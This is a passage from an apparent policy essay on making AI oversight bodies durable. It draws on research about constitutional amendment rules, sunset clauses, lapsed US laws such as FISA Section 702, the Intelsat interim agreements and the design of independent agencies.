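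Tsebelis tested his rigidity index alongside the same social capital scores for the 57 countries. Countries with more civic activism passed more amendments overall, but none of the scores helped predict significant or fundamental ones. Rigidity was usually a more reliable predictor, but it too was not statistically significant for amendments overall when he paired it with trust alone or group membership alone. The full models explained between 11% and 21% of the variation between countries, so most of it remains unexplained by rules or by culture as measured so far. The safest reading is that demanding rules slow change in working democracies, and that easy rules can't be expected to bring about an update when no one is pressing for it.

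### Do flexible constitutions last longer?

How often a constitution changes is a different question from how long it lasts. Elkins and his colleagues counted 792 constitutional systems between 1789 and 2006. Countries had replaced 518 of them and suspended another 82, and 192 were still in force. Half could be expected to end within 18 years, close to the 19-year maximum Jefferson had proposed, and 19% to last 50 years. The average lifespan was 32 years in Western Europe, 12 in Latin America and 10 in Africa.

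Elkins and colleagues attribute these deaths mainly to the ambition of presidents and other chief executives. An executive constrained by the constitution can accept its limits, have it changed lawfully, or discard it. The choice depends partly on how likely others are to resist and how difficult lawful change would be. If amendment is easy, an executive who would otherwise have overthrown the constitution may amend it instead, and it survives. Presidential term limits show all three outcomes. In 1937, Getúlio Vargas, barred from re-election by Brazil's constitution, declared it void and issued another. In the 1990s, presidents in Brazil and Argentina obtained amendments that let them run again. Mexican presidents have kept to a single term for generations.

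To test the theory, the researchers used survival analysis, which medical statisticians use to estimate how a treatment changes patients' life expectancy. The method can include constitutions still in force. They accounted for wars, coups, changes of regime, wealth and ethnic divisions. The two strongest protective features were ease of amendment and a court with the power to review laws against the constitution. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend.

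That gap is large enough to deserve some suspicion. Elkins and colleagues wanted to measure ease of amendment from the procedures alone, but could not tell in advance which combinations were hardest. They therefore estimated how much each procedure affected how often constitutions were amended, holding other factors constant, and scored each constitution accordingly. So the score depends partly on what countries did, and a country with calm, cooperative politics may both amend smoothly and keep its constitution for reasons that have little to do with the procedure. Elkins and colleagues also acknowledge that their method does not fully account for the uncertainty in the score.

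Their 2009 book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, qualified the finding. Flexibility still helped constitutions last overall, but at very high flexibility the risk of a constitution ending rose again. Tsebelis doubts this. He reads the results as showing that the risk starts to rise at the middle of the range, not at the extreme, and he suspects that dictatorships in the sample produce the pattern. His own data cannot settle the question because they include only constitutions still in force. Of the nine in his sample that had lasted more than a century, six were flexible (the Netherlands, Belgium, Luxembourg, Norway, New Zealand and Britain) and three were rigid (the United States, Canada and Austria). This is slight support for the view that flexibility helps, especially since all nine countries are rich today.

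Norway's constitution dates from 1814, and the Norwegian parliament has amended it hundreds of times. Members must propose an amendment before an election, and the next parliament must pass it by a two-thirds majority, which is a fairly low threshold. The text also forbids amendments that contradict the constitution's principles. Norway shows that a constitution can change constantly without being easy to hijack, though one case can't show how much each rule contributed to this result, and long stretches of peace and prosperity also helped.

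### Easy amendment in the wrong hands

How long a constitution lasts is a poor measure of its success if it survives by giving way under pressure. In the data of Elkins and colleagues, a constitution that let a president remove his own term limit counts as a survivor. Contiades and Fotiadou (2019) use a more demanding standard, under which a resilient constitution can respond to a severe crisis while keeping its binding force and allowing democracy and the rule of law to hold up.

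*Abusive Constitutionalism* (Landau, 2013) gave the usual name to the practice of using lawful constitutional change to make a country significantly less democratic. One of its cases is Hungary, where the Fidesz party won about 53% of the vote in 2010, but the electoral system gave it just over two-thirds of the seats, enough to amend the constitution alone. Fidesz cut back the powers of the Constitutional Court and adopted an entirely new constitution the next year. An earlier parliament had required a four-fifths vote on the procedure for drafting a new constitution, but that requirement could be repealed by a two-thirds vote, and Fidesz repealed it before adopting the new constitution.

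Landau and Rosalind Dixon, an Australian scholar of comparative constitutional law, have argued for tiered constitutions as a remedy, with a normal amendment procedure for most provisions and a harder one for the few that an incumbent has most reason to attack. South Africa's 1996 constitution does this. Most amendments need two-thirds of the National Assembly. Changes to the Bill of Rights also need the support of six of the nine provinces. Changes to the founding values need 75% of the Assembly and six provinces. The same requirement applies to changing the clause that sets it, which closes the gap that Fidesz used in Hungary.

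Tiered amendment rules partly answer the objection that a hurdle treats good and bad proposals alike. They sort proposals by subject, which is easier to identify than motive. They also let a constitution's drafters state which commitments they regard as most important. Albert's *The Expressive Function of Constitutional Amendment Rules* finds this function in the Canadian, South African, German and American constitutions. But sorting by subject is crude, because an honest correction to a term-limit clause faces the same barrier as a power grab, and a damaging change to a lower-tier provision faces almost none.

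Some constitutions go further and forbid certain changes. The German Basic Law protects human dignity and the federal structure in this way. Portugal, which has the world's longest list of unamendable subjects according to Garoupa and Botelho, illustrates the danger. Its 1976 constitution, adopted soon after a revolution, included collective ownership of the main means of production on that list. In 1989 the two largest parties agreed on a different economic system and rewrote the supposedly unamendable list to allow it.

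An unamendable clause also needs someone to enforce it. Courts in Turkey and the Czech Republic have struck down amendments that broke such clauses. Colombia's constitution has no unamendable clause, but in 2010 its Constitutional Court stopped a referendum on a third term for President Álvaro Uribe, although it had allowed the amendment that let him seek a second. The Honduran constitution limited presidents to one term and barred any amendment of that limit, but in 2015 the Supreme Court declared the limit inapplicable, and the sitting president won another term in 2017. An incumbent who controls the court can therefore escape a clause that no majority in the legislature could have amended.

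Delay is a gentler device. If two successive parliaments must approve an amendment, with an election in between, the government cannot be sure of finishing what it starts, and voters get a chance to object. Contiades and Fotiadou found that in Greece the election gives voters little say on amendments. The constitution requires an election between the two votes, but Greeks choose a party on its general programme, and constitutional proposals play little part in the campaign. The election makes the process longer without making it more democratic. It still allows for a change of government, which may be enough protection against a plan that suits only the current one.

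Greece's electoral law is a better example. It is an ordinary statute that any parliamentary majority may rewrite, but a new version applies to the next election only if two-thirds of members agree. Otherwise it takes effect at the election after that. In 2016 a left-wing government abolished the bonus seats that went to the largest party. The change fell short of two-thirds, so it first applied in May 2023, when the right was in power. By then the right had passed its own law restoring a bonus, which also had to wait. The May election produced no majority, and the governing party won outright in a second election in June, which used the restored bonus. The delay stopped each side from writing the rules for its own next election, but it also made the country vote under a law that the sitting parliament had already repealed, and then vote again five weeks later.

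### From constitutions to ordinary law

Most AI oversight bodies are created by statutes or weaker instruments, so their founders usually cannot choose an amendment rule. Many lawyers think this is right. According to *Interpreting an Unamendable Text* (2018), a constitution should be somewhat hard to amend, but the statutes and regulations that set economic policy should follow changing conditions.

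The veto-player idea also applies to statutes, because changing one requires the agreement of certain bodies. By Tsebelis's method of counting, an ordinary American statute would score slightly above 1, since it needs a simple majority in two chambers that differ somewhat in composition, plus the president's signature. The average democratic constitution scores 0.88. By this measure, repealing an American statute is harder than amending many countries' constitutions, even before counting the sixty votes that most bills need in the Senate. In Britain, where the House of Commons can ultimately prevail over the Lords, a statute scores about 0.5. The president alone can revoke an executive order, which is why the American order on AI safety was so easily undone. The index ignores politicians' preferences, so it greatly overstates the barriers facing a single party that controls the presidency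 and both chambers.

The pattern for important and trivial changes also seems to hold for ordinary laws. Howell and colleagues, cited by Tsebelis, found that divided US federal governments passed about 30% fewer landmark laws, but no fewer laws of middling importance and rather more trivial ones. An oversight body protected only by the difficulty of legislating is therefore much safer from open abolition than from minor-looking changes to its definitions or budget. The same difficulty also hinders a major expansion of its powers when the technology makes one necessary.

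The argument about survival applies less well to regulators. An executive who cannot lawfully amend a constitution has to take the risk of breaking it, so easier amendment can save the document. A government that dislikes a regulator can repeal its statute with the same vote it would need to amend it, so making amendment easier does little to discourage repeal. Politics may still discourage it, because abolishing a body attracts more attention than trimming its mandate, and a government that can fix its particular complaint has less reason to abolish the body. This is plausible, but nobody has established it for regulators with data comparable to those for constitutions.

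However much amendment culture matters, it takes time to form. Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions are most likely to be replaced at around ten and thirty-five years, and that the risk stays fairly high until nearly fifty. By then people have learned what the document says and expect others to defend it. British restraint over constitutional questions also rests on long practice. AI oversight bodies are only a few years old, so their founders cannot count on such habits to protect these bodies from the next government.

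The amount of detail matters in both constitutions and statutes. Elkins and colleagues note that Germany's 1871 constitution devoted 11 of its 78 articles to railways and the telegraph, the leading technologies of the day. A statute that fixes the number of computing operations above which an AI model needs testing contains a similar detail, which only the legislature can change.

Ordinary legislation could borrow a device from Greek electoral law by providing that changes to an AI regulator's dismissal rules or budget take effect only after the next election, while changes to its tests apply at once. A majority could still make the delayed changes, but not in time to rescue a favoured company from a pending decision. In Greece the delay binds parliament because the constitution imposes it. If only a statute imposed the delay, a later majority could repeal it and make the change in a single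 bill, much as Fidesz did in two steps with the four-fifths rule. On its own, such a clause could at most force a government to vote openly to skip the wait.

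## What do sunset clauses achieve?

Demanding amendment rules protect a law by making it hard to change. When a law has a sunset clause, the same obstacles make it hard to keep, because it expires unless it is renewed. Jefferson wanted every law to have an expiry date. In the United States, the House, the Senate or the president can usually block the renewal of an expiring statute, just as each can usually block the repeal of a permanent one.

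*Temporary Legislation* (Gersen 2007) recounts a debate in the First Congress over whether the law on import duties should expire. Elbridge Gerry argued that without an end date, the president or a single chamber could block its repeal. Madison proposed the end date and won. Less than a year later, he explained to Jefferson why making every law expire would be a mistake.

A review clause is much weaker, because it requires a law to be re-examined by a set date but leaves it in force. Since 1998, for example, the US telecommunications regulator has had to ask every two years whether competition has made any of its rules unnecessary. If it does this carelessly, the rules stay in force. The review duties in the EU's AI Act also work this way.

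A sunset clause can also be conditional, so that the law expires unless an evaluation finds that it has worked. If a favourable evaluation is enough to keep the law in force, the evaluators effectively decide its fate instead of the legislature, and lobbying shifts to them.

### The case for temporary laws

Gersen's main argument is that a sunset clause makes a legislature decide twice, so it can learn in between. This helps most when the first decision had a good chance of being wrong. When the first decision was probably right, an expiry date makes supporters go through the legislative process again and gives opponents an opportunity to end a good law.

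Gersen thinks temporary laws suit newly recognised risks best. After a disaster, people tend to overestimate the chance of another one, and politicians find it hard to resist demands for a law. A temporary law lets politicians respond at once and put off any long-term commitment until the alarm has faded.

Temporary laws may also make lobbyists more honest. Legislators often depend on companies for the facts about an industry, and if a law comes up for renewal in five years, they can punish a company that misled them. Gersen compares this to venture capital, where investors who know less than the founders invest in stages and can stop at each one. The comparison fits AI well, since developers hold much of the evidence a legislature would need.

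An expiry date should also give companies less reason to lobby over a law. Suppose a law brings a company a benefit of *v* each year, and the company values next year's benefit at a fraction δ of this year's. A permanent law is then worth *v*/(1 − δ), which is 10*v* if δ is 0.9. A law certain to end after five years is worth about 4.1*v*. The company should therefore spend less on getting favourable terms into a temporary law, which partly addresses the worry that the first AI law will lock in the gains of the companies it regulates. For the same reason, a company should fight less hard against a temporary burden. Both effects shrink as renewal becomes more likely.

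Finally, expiry shifts power between current and future legislatures. The current majority sets part of a later majority's agenda and leaves it some of the work of reaching agreement. But the current majority's law lapses unless legislators who never agreed to the original bargain vote to renew it.

### Kysar's reply

Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, argues for the opposite presumption. Congress can amend a permanent law whenever it learns something, so learning does not require an expiry date. Kysar's example is the ban on HIV-positive foreigners entering the United States, which Congress wrote into statute in 1993 and removed in 2008 after scientific opinion had changed. The example also counts against the argument, since the correction took fifteen years.

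Kysar also doubts that much learning happens at renewal. Legislators may ignore new evidence and vote as they always intended to, while the same interest groups press for the same things at each deadline. Congress renews many American tax provisions every year or two, but Kysar sees little sign that it reviews them when it does. Lobbyists benefit because they are paid again, and members of Congress benefit because they can collect campaign contributions again. Repeated contact might make lobbyists more truthful, as Gersen hopes, but it might also draw legislators closer to the industry.

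A temporary law can distort the evidence it was meant to produce. Companies may put off expensive changes if they expect a rule to expire. A developer that would build a testing department under a permanent requirement might hire contractors under a five-year one. The trial would then show high costs and poor results, which would be weak evidence of how a lasting rule would work.

In discussing new risks, Kysar points out that people can also underreact. They tolerate dangers they are used to and resent the certain cost of a rule more than the uncertain harm it prevents. Lawmakers fought for decades to regulate lead, asbestos and cigarettes.

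The two positions overlap. Gersen favours temporary laws mainly where uncertainty is high, and Kysar's presumption against them is weakest for emergencies and experiments. AI could fit both descriptions. Gersen and Kysar differ here on whether a legislature acting now would be more likely to exaggerate the danger or to underestimate it, and the case for an expiry date is much stronger if exaggeration is the more likely error.

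An expiry date also does not guarantee that a bad law will end. *Unintended Legislative Inertia* (Eyal-Cohen, 2021) traces a large public subsidy that began as a local fix for a temporary problem and grew in scope and size until repeal became extremely difficult.

### What comes back when a law lapses

A temporary law's renewal may depend less on its quality than people expect. Oh argues in *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* that renewal depends on whether certain key officials would accept the permanent policy that returns if the law expires. In the United States, these officials are the president, the median member of the House majority, and the sixtieth senator, whose vote is needed to overcome a filibuster.

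A simplified example shows why. Suppose policies range from 0, no oversight, to 10, very strict oversight, and everyone prefers policies closer to their own position. The most sceptical key figure is at 3 and the most favourable is at 7.

- If expiry would bring back a policy of 0, the sceptic prefers anything between 0 and 6 to a lapse, and the other key figures will accept that too. Some version of the law will pass.
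- If expiry would bring back a policy of 4, the sceptic will accept only a move down and the supporter only a move up. Nothing passes and the law lapses, even if it has worked well.

The drafters of a federal AI law can influence whether it is renewed by choosing what happens when it expires. If the law displaced state AI laws while it was in force, those laws would apply again on expiry, and developers who dislike complying with many different state rules would have a reason to support renewal. If the federal law replaced nothing, its expiry would leave developers free of oversight, and they could wait for it to lapse. The model assumes that the key figures vote on the law itself, but several real lapses happened because they were fighting about something else.

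### Do sunsets help laws pass?

A law's supporters usually accept an expiry date to win over doubters. There is some evidence that this works. Fagan and Bilgel, as summarised in *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022), randomly sampled 1,025 bills introduced in the US Congress between 2007 and 2009. About 13% of the bills with a time limit became law, compared with 5% of the permanent ones. Fagan and Bilgel estimated that adding a sunset raised a bill's chance of passing by about 60%. But their model assumes that sunsets make bills easier to enact, and bills with time limits may differ in other ways, such as by more often being routine spending measures that Congress has to pass.

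Underhill and Ayres tested the effect with a randomised experiment on 1,639 American adults, recruited online in autumn 2019. Each person read about one proposed law, which aimed either to reduce deaths from drug overdoses or to improve the health of people on Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for poorer Americans. The proposals were liberal, conservative or neutral. One overdose law, for example, legalised supervised drug-injection sites, and another increased the penalties for possession. A third of the proposals had no expiry date, a third ended after five years unless Congress renewed them, and a third ended after five years unless the health department certified that they had worked.

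Averaged over everyone, neither kind of sunset increased support. Sunsets increased support only for conservative laws, because liberals became more willing to accept them. Conservatives did not become more willing to accept liberal laws. Underhill and Ayres call this a "sucker" effect, in which only one side compromises.

This result needs replication before anyone builds a strategy on it. The study was large enough to test its main question, but its 857 liberals and 556 conservatives were too few to compare the two groups reliably. It also ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. Both policy goals appealed more to liberals, and the respondents were ordinary people, not legislators with experience of earlier sunset clauses. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an expiry date will win votes for AI oversight, particularly from people who object to it on principle.

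### Reviewing agencies in Texas and elsewhere

The best record of sunsets for whole public bodies comes from American states. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and about half the states had one within a few years. These laws were a reaction against the growth of regulatory agencies. Typically, an agency ends after four to twelve years unless the legislature renews it after a review.

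*Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) collected 505 recent reviews from eleven states. It was written for the Mercatus Center, which generally favours lighter regulation. Legislatures ended 104 (21%) of the boards or laws reviewed. Ohio accounts for most of the 104 because it reviews many small boards and ad hoc committees. Without Ohio, the figure is about 11%. Four of the eleven states ended nothing.

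Texas has one of the most developed sunset procedures. Most agencies come up for review about every twelve years. The agency first writes a self-assessment. The staff of the Sunset Advisory Commission, which has ten legislators and two members of the public, then study the agency and publish recommendations. The commission holds hearings and votes on what to propose. The legislature then has to pass a bill to keep the agency. If it doesn't, the agency has a year to wind up its affairs.

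Between 2006 and 2013, Texas reviewed 79 bodies and abolished 14. Baugus and Bose cite a Nevada study that put the savings from Texas reviews over 27 years at about $784 million, compared with $29 million spent on the reviews. The savings figure comes from official forecasts of each bill's effects, so it is less certain than it looks. Jonathan Waller, whose doctoral research they also cite, found no statistically significant difference in spending between states with sunset laws and states without them.

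Baugus and Bose expected to find that legislators used the reviews mainly to extract donations. They found only weak evidence of this, and concluded that the threat of closure instead helps legislators influence agencies. Once a legislature has created an agency, the governor runs it day to day, and the agency drifts towards the governor's preferences. Many state legislators work part-time and have trouble even getting answers from officials, but an agency that needs their votes to survive listens to them. Most reviews therefore end in changes to an agency, and closures have to be just common enough to keep the threat credible. Texas let its dental board expire when the board failed to reach a compromise that legislators wanted, and had to re-create it in 1995.

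The threat of expiry is useful for accountability but awkward for independence, because an agency that must please the legislature to survive is exposed to whoever influences the legislature. Legislators can also use the threat for purposes unrelated to the agency's conduct. In 2017 Dan Patrick, who presided over the Texas Senate, held back the bill that would have preserved the state medical board and four smaller boards, in order to force a special session on a bill restricting which bathrooms transgender people could use. He got the session, but the bathroom bill failed, and the legislature saved the boards.

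In a survey published in 1990, Richard Kearney found that twelve states had stopped their sunset reviews, citing the cost, lobbying by interested groups and disappointment at how few agencies closed.

### Four lapses

The US ban on certain semi-automatic "assault weapons" and large magazines took effect in September 1994 for ten years. In 1996 the House voted 239 to 173 to repeal it, but the Senate did not act on the repeal and the ban survived. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to extend the ban, as an amendment to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits, and then rejected the whole bill. The House never voted on an extension, and the ban ended on 13 September 2004. Both times, one chamber voted for a change and the other chamber's inaction decided the outcome.

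The ban also shows that evidence can matter little at renewal. The Justice Department had commissioned an evaluation, led by the criminologist Christopher Koper, but it came out in the summer of 2004, months after the Senate vote. It concluded that renewing the ban would probably reduce gun violence only slightly, and perhaps too little to measure. Congress has not restored the ban since it lapsed. The House passed a new one in 2022 by 217 votes to 213, but the Senate did not take it up.

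The chemical plant security programme is a clearer case of a law lapsing despite wide support. From 2007 the government required plants holding dangerous chemicals to have approved security plans, and by 2023 about 3,200 high-risk sites were covered. On 25 July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme. Senate leaders tried to pass the extension by a fast procedure that needed every senator's consent, and Rand Paul objected. The programme's legal authority ended on 28 July. Inspectors could no longer enforce the security plans, and companies could no longer have workers checked against the government's list of suspected terrorists. Two years later Congress had still not restored the programme. Oh's model would predict renewal, since almost nobody in Congress preferred having no programme. One senator could stop the extension because the deadline left no time for the ordinary procedure.

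The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks with one another and with the government. It expired on 30 September 2025, as the federal government was shutting down over a budget dispute. Congress revived it in November until 30 January 2026, then extended it to 30 September 2026. The law had originally given companies ten years of certainty, but extensions of a few months are a poor basis for their lawyers to approve sharing sensitive information.

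Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is the most instructive of the four. It lets US intelligence agencies require communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. This includes their messages with Americans, which the FBI can search for without a warrant. Critics have used each expiry date to demand limits. When Congress renewed the law for two years in 2024, it wrote the FBI's internal approval procedures for such searches into statute. According to FBI figures in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. The FBI had begun tightening its procedures before 2024, so the renewal can't explain the whole drop, but the approaching deadline also gave the FBI a reason to tighten them.

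In 2026 the bargaining broke down. *Keep Pushing* (Guariglia, 2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reports that a group from both parties held out for a warrant requirement in April, and Congress agreed on an extension of only ten days. A further extension carried the law into June. By then, a dispute over Bill Pulte's appointment as acting director of national intelligence also threatened the vote, according to CBS News' *House to take up last-minute extension of key FISA spy power* (2026). Members of both parties helped defeat the last attempts at a temporary extension, according to ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026), and the law lapsed on 12 June.

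Surveillance did not stop, however. A court approves the programme for a year at a time, and the law lets collection continue until the current approval runs out, which the Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, calculates will be on 17 March 2027. Companies must still hand over data, though McDaniel (2026) reports in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that some lawmakers feared losing intelligence for a time if companies challenged their orders in court. People on all sides expected such challenges to fail.

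A sunset clause is supposed to let a new majority reconsider a law, but the outgoing majority can try to renew it first. As of 18 November, negotiators had not settled whether to revive Section 702 through the annual defence bill. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, argues that supporters want to act before January because the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the programme.

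### Institutions with temporary charters

Some founders have put an end date on an entire institution. The first two national banks of the United States each had a twenty-year charter. Congress refused to renew the first in 1811, when the vice-president broke a tie in the Senate, and Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal of the second in 1832.

The Federal Reserve Act of 1913 also gave the regional Reserve Banks twenty-year charters. Congress made them permanent in February 1927, after several prosperous years. The Great Depression began two years later, and many economists now blame the Federal Reserve for worsening it by letting thousands of banks fail. Had Congress waited, the charters would have come up for renewal in 1934, when the Federal Reserve's reputation was near its lowest.

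Nobody can know whether Congress would have closed the Federal Reserve or used the deadline to improve it. Congress did reorganise it by ordinary legislation in 1933 and 1935, as Kysar's argument would suggest. But the episode shows the danger of removing an expiry date before a new institution's first real test, which is when the institution looks most successful and the date is easiest to remove.

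Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites, used a different arrangement. In 1964 the United States had the technology and wanted to move fast, while European governments did not want a permanent American monopoly. They signed interim agreements that gave Comsat, an American company, about 61% of the shares and the job of managing the system. The agreements required a report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969 but stayed in force until a replacement was ready. Negotiations lasted until 1971, and the permanent agreements took effect in 1973. These limited each member's share of the votes on the governing board to 40% and moved management from Comsat to Intelsat.

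Strictly, this was a review clause with a deadline, not a sunset clause, and no one lost telephone service when the deadline was missed. The clause still led to a real transfer of power, because the Americans needed the other members to provide ground stations and paying customers at the other end of each satellite link.

MacAskill and Rose Hadshar proposed a similar design for AI in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). They argue that the Manhattan Project and the physics laboratory CERN, the usual comparisons for a joint government project to build AGI, are misleading because most uses of AGI would be commercial. Intelsat shows that countries can jointly own a commercially and strategically important technology, and that the leading country can gain from sharing it.

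The interim stage would make such a project easier to start, since nobody would have to settle the permanent division of power before knowing what AGI can do. But the comparison is weakest here, because the United States still needed its partners five years later despite its lead in satellites, while a country that led an AGI project might by then be able to do without them. MacAskill himself describes this danger in his work on lock-in. To protect themselves, the partners would have to keep control of something the leader still needed, such as the Dutch machines that make advanced chips, rather than rely on a promise to renegotiate.

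### AI laws with an end date

Some AI laws already have expiry dates. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 made companies disclose some uses of generative AI and created a state office for AI policy. The act was due to expire in May 2025, but two months earlier the legislature extended it to July 2027 and narrowed the disclosure duty. This is much as Gersen would hope, although the legislature could also have narrowed the duty in a permanent law. The federal programme that coordinates AI research, which Congress created in a law that took effect in January 2021, is due to end after ten years.

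Opponents of regulation have used time limits too. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. A moratorium of that length could have outlasted several generations of AI technology.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is the proposal closest to a safety regulator with a sunset clause. It would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy before releasing them. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. California's SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI safety, has no expiry date.

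If a body that tests models before release lapsed, renewing it later could not fully repair the damage. Developers could release untested models in the gap, and if they published the weights, nobody could recall them. Evaluators with valuable skills would start looking for other jobs well before the deadline. Companies might also stop sharing confidential evidence if the legal protection for it was about to end. All of this could happen without Congress turning against the regulator, as the chemical plant programme shows.

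The risk of a lapse also accumulates. If a well-supported regulator comes up for renewal every five years and has a 90% chance each time, its chance of surviving four renewals is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. At each deadline, the developers would need to win over only one of the people who must agree to renewal, and they could use the threat of a lapse to demand weaker rules even if they never meant to end the programme.

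Drafters can soften a lapse by giving the body a year to wind down, as Texas does, or by letting existing orders run to their own end dates, as Section 702 does. They can also avoid a gap altogether by keeping the old arrangement until a new one replaces it, as in the Intelsat case. But each of these options reduces the fear of a lapse, which is much of what makes legislators return to the subject. A sunset therefore makes more sense for a specific duty that may prove useless, such as a particular pre-release test, than for the body that would judge whether the duty was useful. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would put the same seven-year limit on both.

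## Does independence protect an agency?

A sunset clause makes a legislature reconsider an agency every few years. Between reviews, a government can still, without changing the statute, put a friend in charge, withhold money or tell the agency's lawyers to drop a case. Legislators who want to prevent this write protections into the founding law, and an agency with these protections is called independent.

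No single protection makes an agency independent. Datla and Revesz (2013) showed in *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)* that the American agencies people call independent do not all have removal protection, which allows officials to be removed only for stated causes. The statutes of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Communications Commission do not mention it. Jamison (2026), in *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation*, treats independence as a set of features and thinks the useful question is how much political pressure they can withstand together.

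### How a law insulates an agency

| Device | How it works | How a government gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, staggered terms | Leaders' terms outlast the next election, and seats fall vacant one at a time | It presses members to resign early and fills their seats |
| Removal protection | The government may dismiss a leader only for causes such as neglect of duty | It dismisses the leader anyway and lets the courts decide months later |
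| Board with party balance | Several members must agree, and no party may hold more than a bare majority | It leaves seats empty until the board has no quorum |
| Own funding | Fees, levies or another public body pay for the agency, outside the annual budget | It appoints a leader who asks for less |
| Control of hiring | The agency picks its own staff and can pay enough to compete with industry | It orders hiring freezes, lay-offs or forced moves |
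| Right to publish and litigate | The agency may release findings and sue in its own name without a ministry's approval | It appoints a leader who withdraws the reports and the cases |

Terms of office protect an agency less than their length suggests. The seven governors of the Federal Reserve serve for fourteen years, and one term ends every two years, so a president should fill two seats in four years. Most terms at other American agencies are much shorter. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, cites a finding that appointments alone gave presidents control of the National Labor Relations Board, which rules on disputes between unions and employers, in about two years on average.

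A board can also stop working even if no one is dismissed. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from dismissed civil servants, had no quorum from January 2017 to March 2022, and thousands of undecided cases piled up. Removal protection has lost much of its value in the United States since the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

The right to publish gets less attention, but most American agencies do not have it in full. Under the rules Lewis describes, the White House budget office clears agencies' budget testimony in advance and tells their witnesses to answer Congress frankly but not to volunteer opinions that conflict with the president's programme. For a body that tests AI models, the right to publish could matter more than the length of its director's term. A government that wants its AI industry to grow would have a reason to delay a bad test result,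 and few outsiders would know it existed.

### Why politicians give up control

A party that creates an independent agency gives up some of the power it has just won. The political scientist Terry Moe attributed this to the party's fear of losing the next election. A coalition that expects to lose office would rather have a policy nobody fully controls than one its opponents will soon control.

Rui de Figueiredo refined the argument in 2002, proposing that insulation appeals most to parties that rarely win. As an invented example, suppose a party values its own policy at 1 in each term that the policy is in force, and its opponents' policy at 0. An insulated version works less well because neither side can steer it, and is worth 0.6 in every term. Without insulation, a party that expects to hold office 40% of the time gets an average of 0.4 per term, so it gains by insulating. A party that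 expects to win 80% of the time gets 0.8, so it loses by insulating. Two parties that expect to take turns in office may do better by not wrecking each other's programmes.

Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast gave another reason. The House, the Senate and the president may all prefer a new policy to the old one, yet fail to agree on it because each expects the others to change it afterwards. Detailed statutes and fixed procedures make their promises believable.

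Lewis points out a gap in both explanations. The protections exist because of fear of a new majority, but a new majority can remove them by passing a law. In the United States, laws are hard to pass, which partly closes this gap. Formal protections are weaker in a parliamentary system with two main parties, where one election can transfer full control. Moe and Michael Caldwell argued that governments there rely instead on functional entrenchment, by delivering benefits early and spreading them widely.

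Jamison, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, adds another argument for independent regulators. Once a firm has sunk money into something it cannot move, a government can change the rules and take part of the value. Firms that foresee this invest less. An independent regulator bound by law and judicial review makes such a reversal harder. AI developers and data centre owners have sunk enormous sums, so they may have a stake in an independent regulator even if they dislike regulation. But their interest would be in predictable rules, which could still be very weak.

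### Independence from whom?

Most of the devices in the table limit the control a president or minister has over an agency. *Insulating Agencies* (Barkow 2010) argues that they therefore don't prevent the most common form of capture, which is by industry. An industry is organised, while the public that benefits from regulation is not. The same imbalance leaves an AI safety regulator with few natural defenders. Removal protection doesn't correct it, because companies can still lobby over appointments, complain to the committees that set the agency's budget, supply the data it relies on and offer its officials jobs. A president answers to a national electorate, and may sometimes be the only person with the power and the motive to resist industry pressure.

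Barkow therefore looks for "equalizing factors", design features that offset one-sided pressure. They include secure funding, limits on movement between the agency and the industry, allies such as state enforcement officials, and the power to produce and publish information that draws public attention. In *Designing Agency Independence*, a review of the article, Metzger (2011) makes the general point that how to make an agency independent depends on what it should be independent from.

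Having its own funding protects an agency from the legislature, but if the money comes from fees, the agency may come to depend on the firms that pay them. The Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the American savings banks it supervised, and banks could choose their supervisor. In 2007 Countrywide, then the country's largest mortgage lender, switched to the office from a stricter supervisor. Countrywide nearly collapsed within a year, and Congress abolished the office in 2010. An AI regulator funded by a handful of developers would face a worse version of this problem unless the law fixed the fee and gave the developers no choice of regulator.

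Good design also comes too late for an agency that an industry already controls. In *Agency Hygiene*, a reply to Barkow, Bagley (2010) argues that the political branches then need good information about the capture and the will to act on it, and that it may be a very long time before Congress restructures the agency.

### How long insulated agencies last

Lewis studied 423 US federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 250 (59%) had closed by the end of 1997. Their median life was ten years. This contradicted the common belief that government agencies almost never close, which rested on Herbert Kaufman's 1976 finding that only 27 of 421 agencies had done so. Kaufman's method left out agencies that opened and closed between his two survey dates. But Lewis counted some reorganisations as closures, and he notes that another agency nearly always takes over the work.

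Lewis then estimated how each feature changed an agency's expected life, holding constant the other features, the agency's type of work, and the politics at the time of its creation. The multipliers below follow from his coefficients.

| Feature | Expected life multiplied by | Chance of surviving fifty years |
|---|---|---|
| Created by statute, not executive action | 1.6 | 20 to 30 percentage points higher |
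| Outside normal White House budget review | 4.1 | About 60%, against 20% |
| Fixed terms for leaders | 1.5 | About 35%, against 25% |
| Party balance | 3.2 | More than twice as high |
| Run by a board or commission | 0.5 | About a third as high |

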